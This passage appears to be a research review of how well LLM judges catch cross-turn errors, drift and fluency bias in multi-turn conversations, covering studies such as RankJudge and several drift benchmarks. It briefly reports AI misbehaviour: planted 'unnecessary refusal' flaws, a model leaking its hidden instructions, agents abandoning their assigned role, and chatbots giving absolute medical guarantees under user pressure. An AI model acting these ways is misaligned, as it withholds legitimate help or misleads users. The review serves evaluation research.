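| Wrong price or total | One turn and the cart | Low |
| Phantom item in the cart | Several turns | Low |
| Order placed without a clear yes, or not placed after one | Several turns | Very low |
| Agent stuck in escalation after "nevermind" | Whole session | Almost never |
| Agent loses track of which order the user means | Whole session | Almost never |

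In one example of the last kind, a user asks for the total for a flat white, then asks how much caffeine it has and whether it is stronger than a latte, and finally tells the agent to confirm the order. A reader has to go back three turns to check whether the agent confirmed the right item at the right price.

The pattern in the table is what we would expect if judges had trouble with cross-turn errors. But the ratings are words, not counts, so we can't tell how large the difference is or how many cases each rating is based on. Several of these errors also differ from the late contradiction in the dinner plan. For example, to spot a phantom item, a judge may need to know what is actually in the cart, which the conversation alone might not show.

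Part of the problem is the judge's rubric (its list of things to grade), which had no category for 15 of the 30 patterns that the human review found across three batches. Eight of those 15 were failures to keep track of things such as the cart or quantities, three broke rules about confirmation or budget, two were failures to recover from a derailed conversation, and two were safety problems. In one scenario, a user asks what is in the cart, says they have just realised they are allergic to dairy, and tells the agent to confirm anyway. A safe agent would check the cart for dairy before placing the order. The judge did complain about this type of conversation, but it classified the problem as one of brand voice.

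The judge filed almost all problems with the cart or with confirming an order under brand voice. In a set of 220 rounds, it wrote bug notes on 125. Based on a keyword search, 114 of the notes described such problems, and the judge filed 113 of those under brand voice.

The notes had no effect because the gate didn't use them or the judge's scores. It failed a round only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a hard-coded rule. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, each time because the agent hadn't replied. The study's most striking result, no failures in 100 rounds, is therefore almost no evidence of how well a language model can judge, since a perfect judge connected to the same gate would have produced the same result.

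Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge often detects the defects, but the rubric and the gate then discard its observations. Their evidence that observations are discarded is strong, but the claim about detection needs more support because they didn't match the judge's notes to the defects that people had confirmed. A judge that writes a bug note on 57% of rounds will flag many faulty rounds by chance.

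Another part of the study gives some reason to suspect false alarms. Two annotators independently labelled 80 rounds without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 rounds and the other in 9, including 8 that both flagged, so together they flagged 16 rounds, or 20%. If those 80 rounds resemble the 220, the judge wrote notes on at least 37% of rounds in which neither annotator saw anything wrong. Some of those notes may be correct, since each annotator also missed defects that the other found. But until someone checks the notes individually, the judge's recall and false alarm rate are unknown.

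It is also unclear how much of the conversation the judge graded. Zhang and colleagues first say it scores the transcript, but later blame its misses on its scoring only the last turn. If it worked turn by turn, the study is mostly about a badly set-up judge and offers little evidence about one that grades the whole conversation. They don't name the judge model.

The results come from one product and one brand. The simulated customers were more likely than real ones to cancel, change their minds or have complicated dietary needs, which raises the share of cross-turn errors. The finding of 0 out of 23 comes from one analyst's review. Even if the exact rates differ elsewhere, a reported failure rate has to be corrected for the faults the judge misses. If a judge catches 20% of faulty rounds and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 10% means the true rate is about 50%. If the reported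 rate is zero, no correction can recover the true rate, so someone has to read the transcripts to estimate it.

### Pairs with one planted flaw

*RankJudge*, the benchmark by Tang and colleagues, tests judges under much more favorable conditions. Its conversations are about machine learning papers, biomedical research and companies' financial filings.

To make a pair, the researchers' program picks a source document, a style of user (such as skeptical, misinformed or vague), one of seven flaws and the turn where the flaw should appear. GPT-5.5 then plans and writes two separate conversations about the document. One contains the flaw in the chosen turn. In the other, the assistant faces the same kind of difficulty and handles it well. If the flaw is a made-up answer, for instance, the user in the sound conversation also asks something the document doesn't cover, and the assistant admits it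 doesn't know. This prevents a judge from finding the flawed conversation just by looking for a question the document doesn't answer.

GPT-5.5 also checks that each pair's plan makes sense, that the flaw appears in the right turn and nowhere else, and that the document supports every other claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. Tang and colleagues then dropped 118 pairs on which all the judges got the same result, since such pairs can't help rank the judges. They read 120 of the rest and found 17 to be ambiguous or mislabelled, mostly among the pairs that judges found hardest. After removing those 17 and the hardest 5% of what was left, they had 652 pairs.

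The prompt contains the document, both conversations and definitions of the seven flaws, and it states that the worse conversation has exactly one bad reply. The judge must name the better conversation, the bad turn and the type of flaw, and it gets credit only if all three are right. In a three-turn conversation there are 2 × 3 × 7 = 42 possible answers, so a random guess is right about 2% of the time.

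In one pair, a user asks about some variables in a machine learning method, and the assistant replies that it can't tell whether the model learns them, although the paper is clear that it doesn't. The correct label for this flaw is "unnecessary refusal". The weakest judge, gpt-oss-20b, picked the right conversation and turn but labeled the flaw "evasion", so it got no credit.

Weak judges overuse the evasion label. Among the lowest-ranked judges, the share of flaws labeled evasion was up to 42 percentage points too high. This habit can earn them undeserved credit when the flaw really is evasion. On one such pair, about a Monsanto filing, 13 of the 21 judges were completely right, including gpt-oss-20b, but GPT-5.5, which ranked second overall, chose the wrong conversation.

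#### From ratings to probabilities

Tang and colleagues rate the judges on the Elo scale familiar from chess. Each attempt counts as a match between a judge and a pair of conversations. The judge wins if its answer is completely right, and otherwise the pair wins. The model behind the ratings gives the judge's chance of winning as

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_pair − R_judge) / 400))

The top judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, is rated 1959. The hardest type of flaw, failing to ask for clarification when the user's question is ambiguous, has a median rating of 1525. The 434-point difference gives Gemini a predicted chance of 1 / (1 + 10^(−1.085)), or about 92%, of catching a flaw with that median rating. For gpt-oss-20b, rated 762, the same formula gives about 1%.

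The next hardest flaw is a disorganised answer, with a median of 1475. The two easiest flaws, unnecessary refusals and made-up answers, both have a median of 849. The table applies the formula to six of the 21 judges.

| Judge | Rank | Rating | Missed clarification (1525) | Disorganised answer (1475) | Refusal or made-up answer (849) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 1959 | 92% | 94% | over 99% |
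| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 1867 | 88% | 91% | over 99% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 5 | 1706 | 74% | 79% | 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | 11 | 1510 | 48% | 55% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 16 | 1342 | 26% | 32% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 | 762 | 1% | 2% | 38% |

These are the model's predictions for a pair of median difficulty, not measured success rates. Tang and colleagues warn on their project page that the ratings are meaningful only as a ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating has a margin of error of 80 points, which alone means the 92% could be anywhere between about 88% and 95%. Even so, the gap between the best and worst judges is far too large to be due to chance.

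#### Contradictions and forgotten instructions

Two of the seven flaws, contradictions and forgotten instructions, are the cross-turn errors most relevant here. The planted contradictions are subtle. The generator's instructions give the example of a "primary factor" in one turn that becomes "one of several factors" in a later turn, with different wording around it. For a forgotten instruction, the user sets a rule early on, such as to cover only one set of results or to skip the reasoning, and the assistant follows it for a while, then breaks it without saying so.

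Tang and colleagues don't give median ratings for these two flaws, but both must fall between those of the second hardest type and the easiest, a range of 849 to 1475. By the formula, Gemini 3.1 Pro would fully identify a typical planted contradiction at least 94% of the time. Opus 4.7 would do so between 55% and 98% of the time, and gpt-oss-20b between 2% and 38%.

At least one judge failed on nearly every contradiction. All 21 judges produced the same result on only 2 of the 96 contradictions that passed the automatic checks, compared with 52 of 156 made-up answers. But few contradictions were among the hardest pairs. Removing the hardest 5% eliminated 4 of the remaining 92 contradictions and 1 of 80 forgotten instructions, compared with 23 of 126 missed clarifications. The four strongest judges rarely mislabeled contradictions, while the four weakest often called them evasion. The weaker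 judges therefore probably noticed some of the contradictions they failed on but gave them the wrong label.

*RankJudge* suggests that the best LLM judges can detect contradictions, but this result may not extend to long conversations. The generator's prompt has a placeholder for the number of turns, and Tang and colleagues don't report what number they used. In the only pair of conversations they print in full, each conversation has three turns, so two statements can be at most two turns apart. The buffet in the dinner plan was ten turns away from the statement it contradicted.

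The source document also makes planted contradictions easier to catch. The earlier statement is always correct, so the later one usually conflicts with the document as well, and a judge can catch it by comparing each reply with the document, without using the earlier turns. The judge would still have to work out that the flaw is a contradiction and not a made-up answer, but that is easier once it has found the bad turn. A judge can't catch a forgotten instruction this way, because the document doesn't contain the user's instructions. Forgotten instructions are therefore the better test of whether a judge uses the earlier turns, and a separate score for them would be useful.

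Finally, the judge starts from the premise that there is exactly one flaw, so it never has to decide whether one exists. In ordinary grading, most conversations might have no flaw. Tang and colleagues came closer to ordinary grading in a smaller test on 100 pairs, where each judge saw one conversation at a time, scored it from 1 to 10 and reported whether it contained a flaw. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the sound conversations more than 4 points higher on average than the flawed ones. For the three weakest judges, the gap was less than 1 point. The paper reports only the scores, not the yes-or-no answers about flaws, which would give recall and false alarm rates directly.

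The food-ordering judge and the best judges in *RankJudge* had such different tasks that their results don't conflict. The food-ordering judge had to fit whatever it detected into three categories, none of which suited a cart error. The *RankJudge* judges were given a definition of the flaw and told that the flaw was present.

### Prompt changes

Opus 4.7, Anthropic's flagship model at the time, ranked below the cheaper Sonnet 4.6. Tang and colleagues tried to improve Opus's judging by reading through its wrong answers and writing four new prompts to address them.

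One prompt added hints about easily confused flaws, such as that a contradiction on a side issue is still a contradiction and not evasion. Another had the judge compare two or three possible flaws before choosing one. A third combined this comparison with strict rules for telling the flaws apart. The last had the judge first answer five yes-or-no questions about the bad turn, including whether anything in it was inconsistent with an earlier turn, and then make the comparison.

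None of the prompts made Opus 4.7 as accurate as Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 with the original prompt. Tang and colleagues conclude that prompting can't close a gap in capability and that developers would do better to switch judges.

The researchers' own explanation of the gap suggests that Opus 4.7 may have reasoned too little. It decides for itself how long to reason, and it averaged only 549 tokens per pair, compared with 1,723 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Longer reasoning might help, but the researchers left every model on its default reasoning setting. Several mid-ranked judges used 7,000 to 10,000 tokens per pair without doing especially well, so longer reasoning wouldn't guarantee better results. The experiment shows only that four prompts failed on one model at one setting. All four prompts concern how to classify a flaw after finding it, so they wouldn't much help a judge that had overlooked the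 conflict.

### Judges and conversations from the same model

GPT-5.5 wrote the conversations, which may have helped it rank second as a judge. To check, Tang and colleagues had Opus 4.7 write a smaller set, kept the rest of the process the same, and ranked the judges again on 107 of the new pairs. GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd place to 7th, and Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd. The other 19 judges stayed in almost the same order (Spearman's correlation 0.98), with Gemini 3.1 Pro first both times.

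Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, which usually means that a judge favors its own writing over another model's. That can't be the whole explanation here, because the same model wrote both conversations in each pair. A simpler possibility is that a model interprets the definition of a flaw the same way when it plants the flaw as when it judges, so GPT-5.5 would write an "evasive" answer that it would later label evasive.

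In either case, a benchmark's designers shouldn't rank the model that wrote the test alongside the others without a check like this one. The result is harder to apply to a company that uses one model as both assistant and judge, because in *RankJudge* the model plants each flaw on purpose. An assistant that contradicts itself by accident has presumably failed to detect the conflict, and a judge built on the same model could well miss it too.

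## Do judges notice gradual drift?

A conversation can drift a long way without any two statements contradicting each other. The topic drifts if the assistant in the dinner conversation moves from the menu to the wine, then to the vineyard, then to the best month for a holiday in Tuscany. Each reply is accurate and follows naturally from the last, but the user still has no plan for the caterer. The tone drifts if the assistant starts out businesslike and gets a little more playful with each reply, until the note to the caterer is too playful for a business message. The role drifts if an assistant that is booking the hall for the user gradually starts to speak on behalf of the hall's management.

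A conversation can also drift from its goal while staying on topic. In *Stay Focused* (2026), eight experts examined 170 debates in which groups of language models had drifted from the problem they were meant to solve. The most common issue, in 35% of cases, was a lack of progress.

None of this is an error if the user asked for it. A user who brings up Tuscany should get an answer about Tuscany. Unfortunately, researchers call these cases "drift" too. *When Users Change Their Minds* (2026) uses "intent drift" to mean that the user changes the goal partway through, and a model succeeds only if it carries out the latest goal. A judge that penalized every move away from the opening request would mark that model down for following the user's new goal.

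### Small steps

Developers often measure topic drift with embeddings. Each embedding is a list of numbers, which defines an arrow (a vector) in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in the two lists, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the arrows. The result is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, which usually means the texts are barely related.

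*Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Task-Specific Conversations?* (2025) tracks drift by comparing each later part of a conversation with the opening topic. Comparing each reply only with the one before it can miss this drift because each change may look small. Two replies with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are 18.2 degrees apart, and these angles can add up over the conversation.

| Steps from the first reply | Similarity with the previous reply | Similarity with the first reply, all steps in one direction | Average similarity with the first reply, steps in random directions |
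|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.95 | −0.02 | 0.77 |

After five steps in one direction, the arrow has turned by about 91 degrees and the last reply is unrelated to the first. This is close to a worst case, because the total turn can't exceed the sum of the steps. That limit follows from the triangle inequality for angles, which *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity* (2021) uses to derive bounds on similarity. If each step goes in a random direction, the average similarity to the first reply shrinks by only 5% per step and takes about 45 steps to fall to 0.1.

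Real conversations seldom move in one direction. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people spoke with a language model under different conditions. In two conditions, the conversations moved back toward their starting context in later turns, while in another they kept moving away. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) compared discussions among language models with Reddit discussions of the same length on the same topics. On a measure of how widely a discussion ranges from its starting point, the Reddit discussions averaged 0.51 and the models' discussions 0.37.

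The arithmetic also doesn't show how a history-aware judge behaves. The opening turn is in its prompt, so it could compare the latest reply with that turn directly. The problem arises for a judge that sees only the last few turns, or for a method that gives credit for any link to recent text. SKG-Eval has this second weakness, even though Shil and Samui included a comparison with the first turn. It gives a new term in a reply full credit if a stated fact connects the term to anything mentioned earlier, including in the previous turn. The consistency score is the higher of this credit and the similarity to the opening, so the comparison with the first turn can raise the score but never lower it. A conversation that wanders from the menu to Tuscany one link at a time could keep nearly full marks for consistency.

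### Tone

The highest reported agreement on drift of tone is a kappa of 0.888, between Gemini 3 Flash and the majority labels of three annotators on whether a turn contained drift (Kotalawala, Dilranga and colleagues, 2026). The annotators checked the labels on a sample of 850 conversations from *CONVODRIFT*, a dataset of 15,727 synthetic conversations. In each six-turn conversation, the user asks for a text such as an email or a tweet, then requests five revisions.

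But the judge had to mark "drift" if the user asked, directly or indirectly, for a more casual or more formal style. It could do this without reading any of the assistant's replies. The result shows that Gemini 3 Flash can recognise a requested change of tone, which is useful for avoiding false alarms, but not that it notices an unwanted one.

An example conversation in the paper shows the difference. The user asks for a tweet about recovery, then a more formal version, then a shorter one. The third reply is shorter, but it also drops the formal tone and brings back the hashtags and most of the opening line from the first draft, none of which the user asked for. The correct label under the dataset's rules is still "no drift", because the third request was only about length and directness.

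A second label comes closer to testing whether the judge notices change. It records whether each reply is more casual than the previous one, more formal, or about the same, and the judge's kappa with the annotators was 0.930. But it only compares neighbouring replies, so if six replies in a row each became slightly more casual, "no change" could be a reasonable label every time.

Both kappas are probably too high as well, because the annotators and the judge were correcting labels that another model had already assigned. Wherever both left a label unchanged, it counted as agreement, even if they hadn't checked it carefully.

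Embeddings wouldn't solve the problem, because they mostly reflect subject matter. In a sample of the conversations, embedding similarity averaged 0.90 between neighbouring replies and 0.85 between the first reply and the last, although the tone had usually changed several times. Word overlap, measured by ROUGE-L, was more sensitive to tone, averaging 0.61 between neighbouring replies when the user hadn't asked for a new tone and 0.43 when the user had.

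### Role

In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) studied speech models that can listen and talk at the same time. Two models spoke to each other for one minute in assigned roles, such as a doctor and a patient. In half the scenarios, one model had instructions to keep changing the subject, and only the other was graded. The judge, Claude Opus 5, read a transcript with time stamps and answered yes, partly or no to whether the graded model had behaved as its own assigned role.

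Five human experts answered the same question about 140 speakers in 100 conversations. The judge agreed with their majority verdict 89.3% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 77% to 88% of the time.

The 89.3% agreement doesn't measure how well the judge detects drift, because Kim and colleagues counted "partly" and "yes" as the same answer. "Partly" includes speakers who started in their role and then left it, so the judge could miss drift that the experts noticed and still be counted as agreeing with them. The figure mainly measures whether the judge can tell speakers who took up their role from speakers who never did. With the three answers kept separate, the Spearman correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.74. The experts chose "partly" 40% less often than the judge did, so the judge may have been more inclined than people to see a lapse.

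The grouping also affects the scores of the speech models. With a cooperative partner, Raon-SpeechChat had the best average for holding its role, 0.68, compared with 0.62 for MiniCPM-o and 0.51 for PersonaPlex. With a partner that kept changing the subject, Raon's average rose to 0.83 and PersonaPlex's fell to 0.29. Yet when Raon talked cooperatively with a copy of itself, it scored 0.72 even though the judge's timings showed that it left its role in more than half of the conversations. Those timings are the most direct record of drift in the study, but Kim and colleagues report no human check of them. One minute is also a short time for gradual drift to develop.

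*Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence that a judge can detect when an agent loses its role. Language models negotiated as customers and sellers of hotel rooms, cars and industrial supplies, with up to about 12 turns each. Some customer agents began to talk like the seller, at turn 7.6 on average. After a hotel quoted a price, for example, one customer agent replied, "I've saved that offer for you", and asked whether it could help with anything else. GPT-4o read each complete conversation and reported whether an agent had taken on its partner's role and, if so, which agent and in which message it first happened.

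Human reviewers who didn't see GPT-4o's answers agreed with it on 91% of conversations (kappa 0.82), and GPT-4o's recall against their labels was 95%. The paper reports a sample of 150 conversations, but the percentages fit a sample of 90. If the sample was 90, GPT-4o flagged 45 conversations, the reviewers agreed with 39 of those flags, and GPT-4o missed 2 conversations that the reviewers flagged.

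The recall is somewhat inflated because half of the sample consisted of conversations that GPT-4o had flagged. In another sample, it flagged only 28%. Missed cases are all among the unflagged conversations, so at that rate its recall would be about 88%. This estimate is rough because it relies on only two known misses, but it would have to be very wrong to suggest that judges don't notice role drift.

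GPT-4o had two advantages, though. Its prompt described both roles and listed telltale phrases, such as a welcome to the hotel from the customer. Many of the failures, although they came late in the conversation, were also clear from a single message, so the judge could compare that message with the role description and didn't have to detect a slow change over several turns.

In *The Slow Drift of Support* (Cheng, Kang and colleagues, 2026), simulated patients talked with three chatbots for up to 20 turns and gradually pushed for more reassurance. After each turn, GPT-5.2 checked the chatbot's reply for a fixed set of breaches, including absolute guarantees ("you will definitely be fine") and taking on the role of a doctor. The first breach came at turn 9.2 on average when the patient followed a set plan, and at turn 4.6 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies.

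This method handles drift by setting a limit in advance. A guarantee is a breach at any turn, so the judge doesn't need to compare it with how cautious the chatbot was at turn 1. But the method misses reassurance that grows stronger for 20 turns and stops just short of a guarantee. Cheng and colleagues reviewed conversations from 20 of the 50 patient profiles to confirm that the recorded breaches were real. They don't describe looking for breaches the judge missed, so its recall is unknown.

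### Direct questions and overall scores

LLM judges often detect a visible departure from a topic or role when asked about it directly. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), GPT-5 compared pairs of replies for how well they stayed on topic, and one of the researchers agreed with its verdict in 75 of 80 cases. *Style over Substance*, which is otherwise critical of LLM judges, reports that they can detect extreme topic drift in group conversations.

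Deciding where drift begins is much harder. When Shekkizhar and colleagues gave the same conversations to four judges, GPT-4o flagged the fewest (28%) and GPT-4.1 the most (46%). They suggest that GPT-4o may be undercounting. But if the human labels carry over to these conversations, the true rate is around 27%, and most of GPT-4.1's extra flags are false alarms. *ContextEcho* (2026), a study of changes in an assistant's persona during long coding sessions, found a similar problem. Two judges' scores had a rank correlation of 0.75 but a kappa of only 0.42, which suggests they largely agreed on which replies had drifted more but not on how much drift was too much.

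Agreement between judges and humans also depends on the question. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), a judge and a human annotator reached a kappa of 0.96 on whether a model had refused a request, but only 0.12 on a task where several answers were often equally acceptable. People also find gradual change hard to mark. Human coders in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads in Collaborative Learning* (2025) reported that topic changes in loosely structured group discussions were inherently ambiguous.

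Much less is known about judges that give one overall score. The history-aware judge's scores on Shil and Samui's drift probes cover sudden substitutions and unconnected claims, not gradual drift. In Shekkizhar and colleagues' study, 93% of all the negotiations ended in a completed deal, and they looked for lost roles only among those. A developer who checked only for a completed deal would have passed every conversation in which they found a lost role. That is a good reason not to rely on task completion, but an LLM judge asked for an overall score might still have marked down a conversation in which the customer talked like a hotel clerk.

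In *Drift No More?* (2025), OpenAI's o1 rated simulated users from 1 to 5 at each turn on how well they kept to their profile and goal. The ratings stayed level or rose slightly as the conversations went on. A separate measure, which compared the word probabilities of the model playing the user with those of a reference model, suggested that the drift itself levelled off. The steady ratings may therefore have been right, rather than a sign that the judge missed the drift.

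Measures that don't depend on a judge could help find harder cases. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracks a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing a reply) and finds that the model drifts from its usual assistant persona most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy. These conversations would test a judge better than one in which a customer agent suddenly offers to confirm the booking.

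The cases closest to the definition of drift remain untested: a topic the assistant keeps extending unasked, a tone that shifts gradually over 20 turns, or a role that changes without a telltale phrase. To test these, researchers would need to give the same judge each conversation twice, once asking directly about drift and once asking for an overall score. If the judge reports the drift when asked about it but gives full marks when asked for a score, the developer can fix the problem by changing the prompt, but if it misses the drift both times, a better question won't be enough.

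## Do judges reward fluent writing over consistency?

A judge may be giving too much credit for good writing if it gives a conversation full marks but reports a fault when asked about it. This fluency bias affects how the judge weighs what it reads, which is a separate problem from failing to notice a conflict in the first place.

Suppose a judge gives the caterer's page in the dinner plan 9 out of 10, even though the buffet conflicts with the narrow room in turn 2. The judge may have detected the conflict and still given the page a 9 because it was so clear, or it may have missed the conflict. We can't tell which from the score alone.

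Some evidence suggests that judges don't always penalize errors they can detect. In *Style Over Substance: Evaluation Biases for Large Language Models*, Wu and Aji had people and language models judge single answers with planted flaws. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. When the evaluators scored each quality separately, the LLM judges improved significantly, especially on factual accuracy. They must have been able to detect some errors that hadn't affected the single score, although a separate question about accuracy may have made them check more carefully.

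*DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026) found that models judged identical claims differently depending on whether they were asked "Is this statement correct?" or "Is this speaker correct?" A wrong verdict therefore doesn't always mean that the model can't recognise the error.

### Six models with similar scores

The claim that judges reward fluency in long conversations relies heavily on one comparison. Shil and Samui gave six language models the user messages from SKG-Probe and scored the resulting conversations with SKG-Eval and with an LLM judge. They describe the judge as a frontier model that read the full conversation, but they don't name it or give its prompt.

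| Model | Human rank | SKG-Eval score | Judge's score | Judge's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1 | 0.766 | 0.988 | 2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 | 0.756 | 0.954 | 5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 3 | 0.742 | 0.971 | 3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4 | 0.741 | 0.994 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 5 | 0.734 | 0.962 | 4 |
| Mistral 7B | 6 | 0.709 | 0.951 | 6 |

Shil and Samui think the judge gave high scores because the replies were fluent. They also report a Kendall's correlation of 0.73 between the judge's ranking and the human one, but the printed scores give 0.33. Of the 15 possible pairs of models, the judge orders 10 as people did and 5 the other way round, because it ranks Llama above three models that people preferred and ranks MiniMax and DeepSeek above Gemma. The correlation is therefore (10 − 5) / 15. A value of 0.73 would require 13 pairs in the human order. A random ranking of the six models would match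 the human order at least as well as the judge did about 23% of the time.

The corrected figure makes the judge look worse, but it isn't evidence of fluency bias. The high scores may have been deserved, since the models' own replies didn't necessarily contain SKG-Probe's planted errors. Shil and Samui report that several models had near-perfect scores for logical consistency but lost points on relevance and on links to earlier turns.

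SKG-Eval's formula also lowers its scores. When there is no reference answer, it measures relevance by the cosine similarity between the user's message and the closest sentence in the reply, which can be well below 1 even for a good answer. Under the default weights, a reply with a similarity of 0.5 and full marks for logic and consistency gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.75. The six models averaged 0.74 on SKG-Eval and 0.97 with the judge, so a gap of this size could appear even if the replies contained no contradictions.

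The judge's scores are not much more tightly bunched than SKG-Eval's, with a range of 0.043 compared with 0.057. SKG-Eval reproduces the human ranking exactly, but its scores for MiniMax and Llama differ by only 0.001.

Most importantly, fluency hardly varied. Shil and Samui note that most of the models wrote highly coherent individual replies. If all six wrote equally well, fluency can't explain why the judge preferred Llama to Gemma. They also write that the ranking differences were "not driven primarily by grammatical quality or local fluency", which seems to conflict with their conclusion. A test for fluency bias needs replies that differ in fluency but not in consistency.

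Chatbot replies used to vary much more in fluency. Mendonça, Lavie and Trancoso (2024), in *On the Benchmarking of LLMs for Open-Domain Dialogue Evaluation*, pointed out that most tests of dialogue judges still used replies from older chatbots. In one example, a speaker says they are chatting with clients online, and the other asks what kind of service they provide. The older chatbot Mitsuku replied, "Is there only one?", which GPT-4 scored 5 for fluency but 2 for relevance. Replies from Claude 3 and Llama 3 both got 5 on both scales, so neither scale could separate them.

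The researchers then had three experts check 100 short conversations written by GPT-3.5, averaging four turns each. The experts found no fluency faults. The judges were 97% to 100% accurate on fluency, but a program that always answered "fluent" would have scored 100%. On coherence, which included avoiding contradictions, the judges' correlations with the experts were only 0.12 to 0.27. Most of the conversations were coherent, so these correlations depend on a small number of faulty ones. The judges had trouble with coherence, but because all the conversations were fluent, the study can't show that good writing was the cause.

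### Group conversations

The strongest evidence that style sways judges comes from *Simple Agents, Biased Judges* (Samanta, Shohan and colleagues, 2026). Six models wrote casual conversations among three characters on ten topics, such as planning a heist or collecting stamps. Each conversation had 12 short utterances. Eight graduate students and three LLM judges compared conversations in pairs for naturalness, engagingness and overall preference. The judges saw each pair in both orders and had to give reasons before deciding. They were told to ignore utterance length and to consider a tie when the conversations were close.

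On overall preference, the LLM judges agreed with people at a kappa of 0.11 to 0.18, while people agreed with one another at 0.29. The judges agreed with one another at 0.68, so they shared a standard that people didn't.

The judges matched the human choice 46% to 49% of the time, compared with about 39% expected by chance. Chance agreement is below 50% because people chose a tie in 21% of comparisons and the judges almost never did. Samanta and colleagues compare the result with a coin toss and call it near random, which is too harsh. When the person had a preference, the judge shared it roughly 58% to 62% of the time. By the same arithmetic, a kappa of 0.29 means that two people made the same choice only about 54% of the time.

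The win rates reveal a larger difference.

| Model that wrote the conversation | Tokens per utterance | People | Llama 3.3 judge | Gemini 3 Flash judge | GPT-5.2 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 31 | 44% | 86% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24 | 44% | 66% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 23 | 46% | 52% | 12% | 42% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 46% | 40% | 84% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 36% | 38% | 36% | 28% |
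| Qwen 3 30B | 18 | 18% | 18% | 14% | 20% |

Human win rates average 39% instead of 50% because of ties, so people liked GPT-5.1 slightly more than average. All three judges liked it far more. Samanta and colleagues link this to length, which explains between 51% and 94% of the variation in each judge's win rates. For people, the figure is 40%, so they also tended to prefer the wordier models. The main difference is that the effect is stronger for the judges. A straight line through the six points rises by 5 to 6 percentage points per extra token for them and by 1.6 for people. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the Gemini judge gave GPT-OSS a 12% win rate and Gemini 3 Pro 84%, although their utterances were almost equally long.

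#### Mixed speakers

To test whether the judges were responding to GPT-5.1's lines in particular, Samanta and colleagues replaced one of three Llama speakers with GPT-5.1 and kept the same topics and characters. Both judges in this test, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, preferred the mixed conversation to the all-Llama one on all ten topics. They also preferred a conversation written entirely by GPT-5.1 to the mixed one on all ten.

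People showed no such pattern. They preferred the mixed conversation 37.5% of the time and the all-Llama one 33.3% of the time, with ties in the rest. These percentages fit a sample of 24 ratings. That is too few to rule out a moderate human preference for GPT-5.1's lines, but enough to make a near-unanimous one very unlikely.

The experiment isolates the effect of having GPT-5.1 write one character's lines. This changes their length, tone and content together, so the experiment doesn't show which change the judges preferred. The result is good evidence that judges and people have different preferences in casual conversation. It doesn't show that judges fail to penalize inconsistency, because the experiment doesn't introduce any contradictions.

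Judges may disagree with people even about style. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5's ratings of style in everyday conversations correlated at only 0.35 with human ratings, on 50 samples.

#### Shuffled utterances

In a test that bears more closely on consistency, Samanta and colleagues randomly reordered the utterances in GPT-5.1's conversations, so that replies no longer followed the remarks they answered. Both judges preferred the shuffled GPT-5.1 conversation to an intact one by Qwen 3 30B on all ten topics.

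This result is striking because the judges were asked which conversation sounded more like real people talking. But the two conversations were written by different models as well as ordered differently, and Qwen was the model that people liked least. The judges may have detected the disorder and still preferred GPT-5.1's lines, or they may have missed it. The paper reports no human ratings for this test, so people might have made the same choice. Comparing each GPT-5.1 conversation with a shuffled copy of itself would isolate the effect of order.

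*Style over Substance*, by the same four researchers, calls the judges "style classifiers", but it also finds that they can detect extreme topic drift, which suggests that they respond to more than style. It reports almost the same kappas, 0.11 to 0.17, and probably draws on the same data, so it shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Conversations with a task

Judges do much better in *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026), where coding agents fix software problems while talking to a simulated user. The judge, Gemma 4 31B, rated whole conversations from 1 to 3 for naturalness and coherence, and people rated 360 of them on the same scales. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.70 for naturalness and 0.51 for coherence. This measure counts a two-point disagreement four times as much as a one-point disagreement. When people had rated two systems significantly differently,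 the judge usually put them in the same order as people did, for all 42 such pairs on naturalness and 43 of 51 on coherence.

Some naturalness problems were easy to spot. GPT-5 sometimes repeated parts of its hidden instructions to the user, and agents based on the Devstral model never replied in 23% to 34% of conversations. The judge rated GPT-5 as less natural than the smaller GPT-5 mini, so it wasn't simply giving the stronger model higher scores.

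We would expect the lower agreement on coherence if judges were better at grading language than logic. But coherence here means that each message follows from the previous ones and that the agent steers towards a solution, asks for missing details and ends the conversation properly. An agent could do all of this and still contradict an earlier statement. King and Flanigan partly attribute the lower kappa to the difficulty of judging all these criteria at once.

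In *MEDAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2025) studied which faults judges miss. They generated conversations in six languages between chatbots and simulated users, each up to 10 turns long, and annotators checked 100 per language for eight kinds of fault. Six language models then did the same task with the same guidelines.

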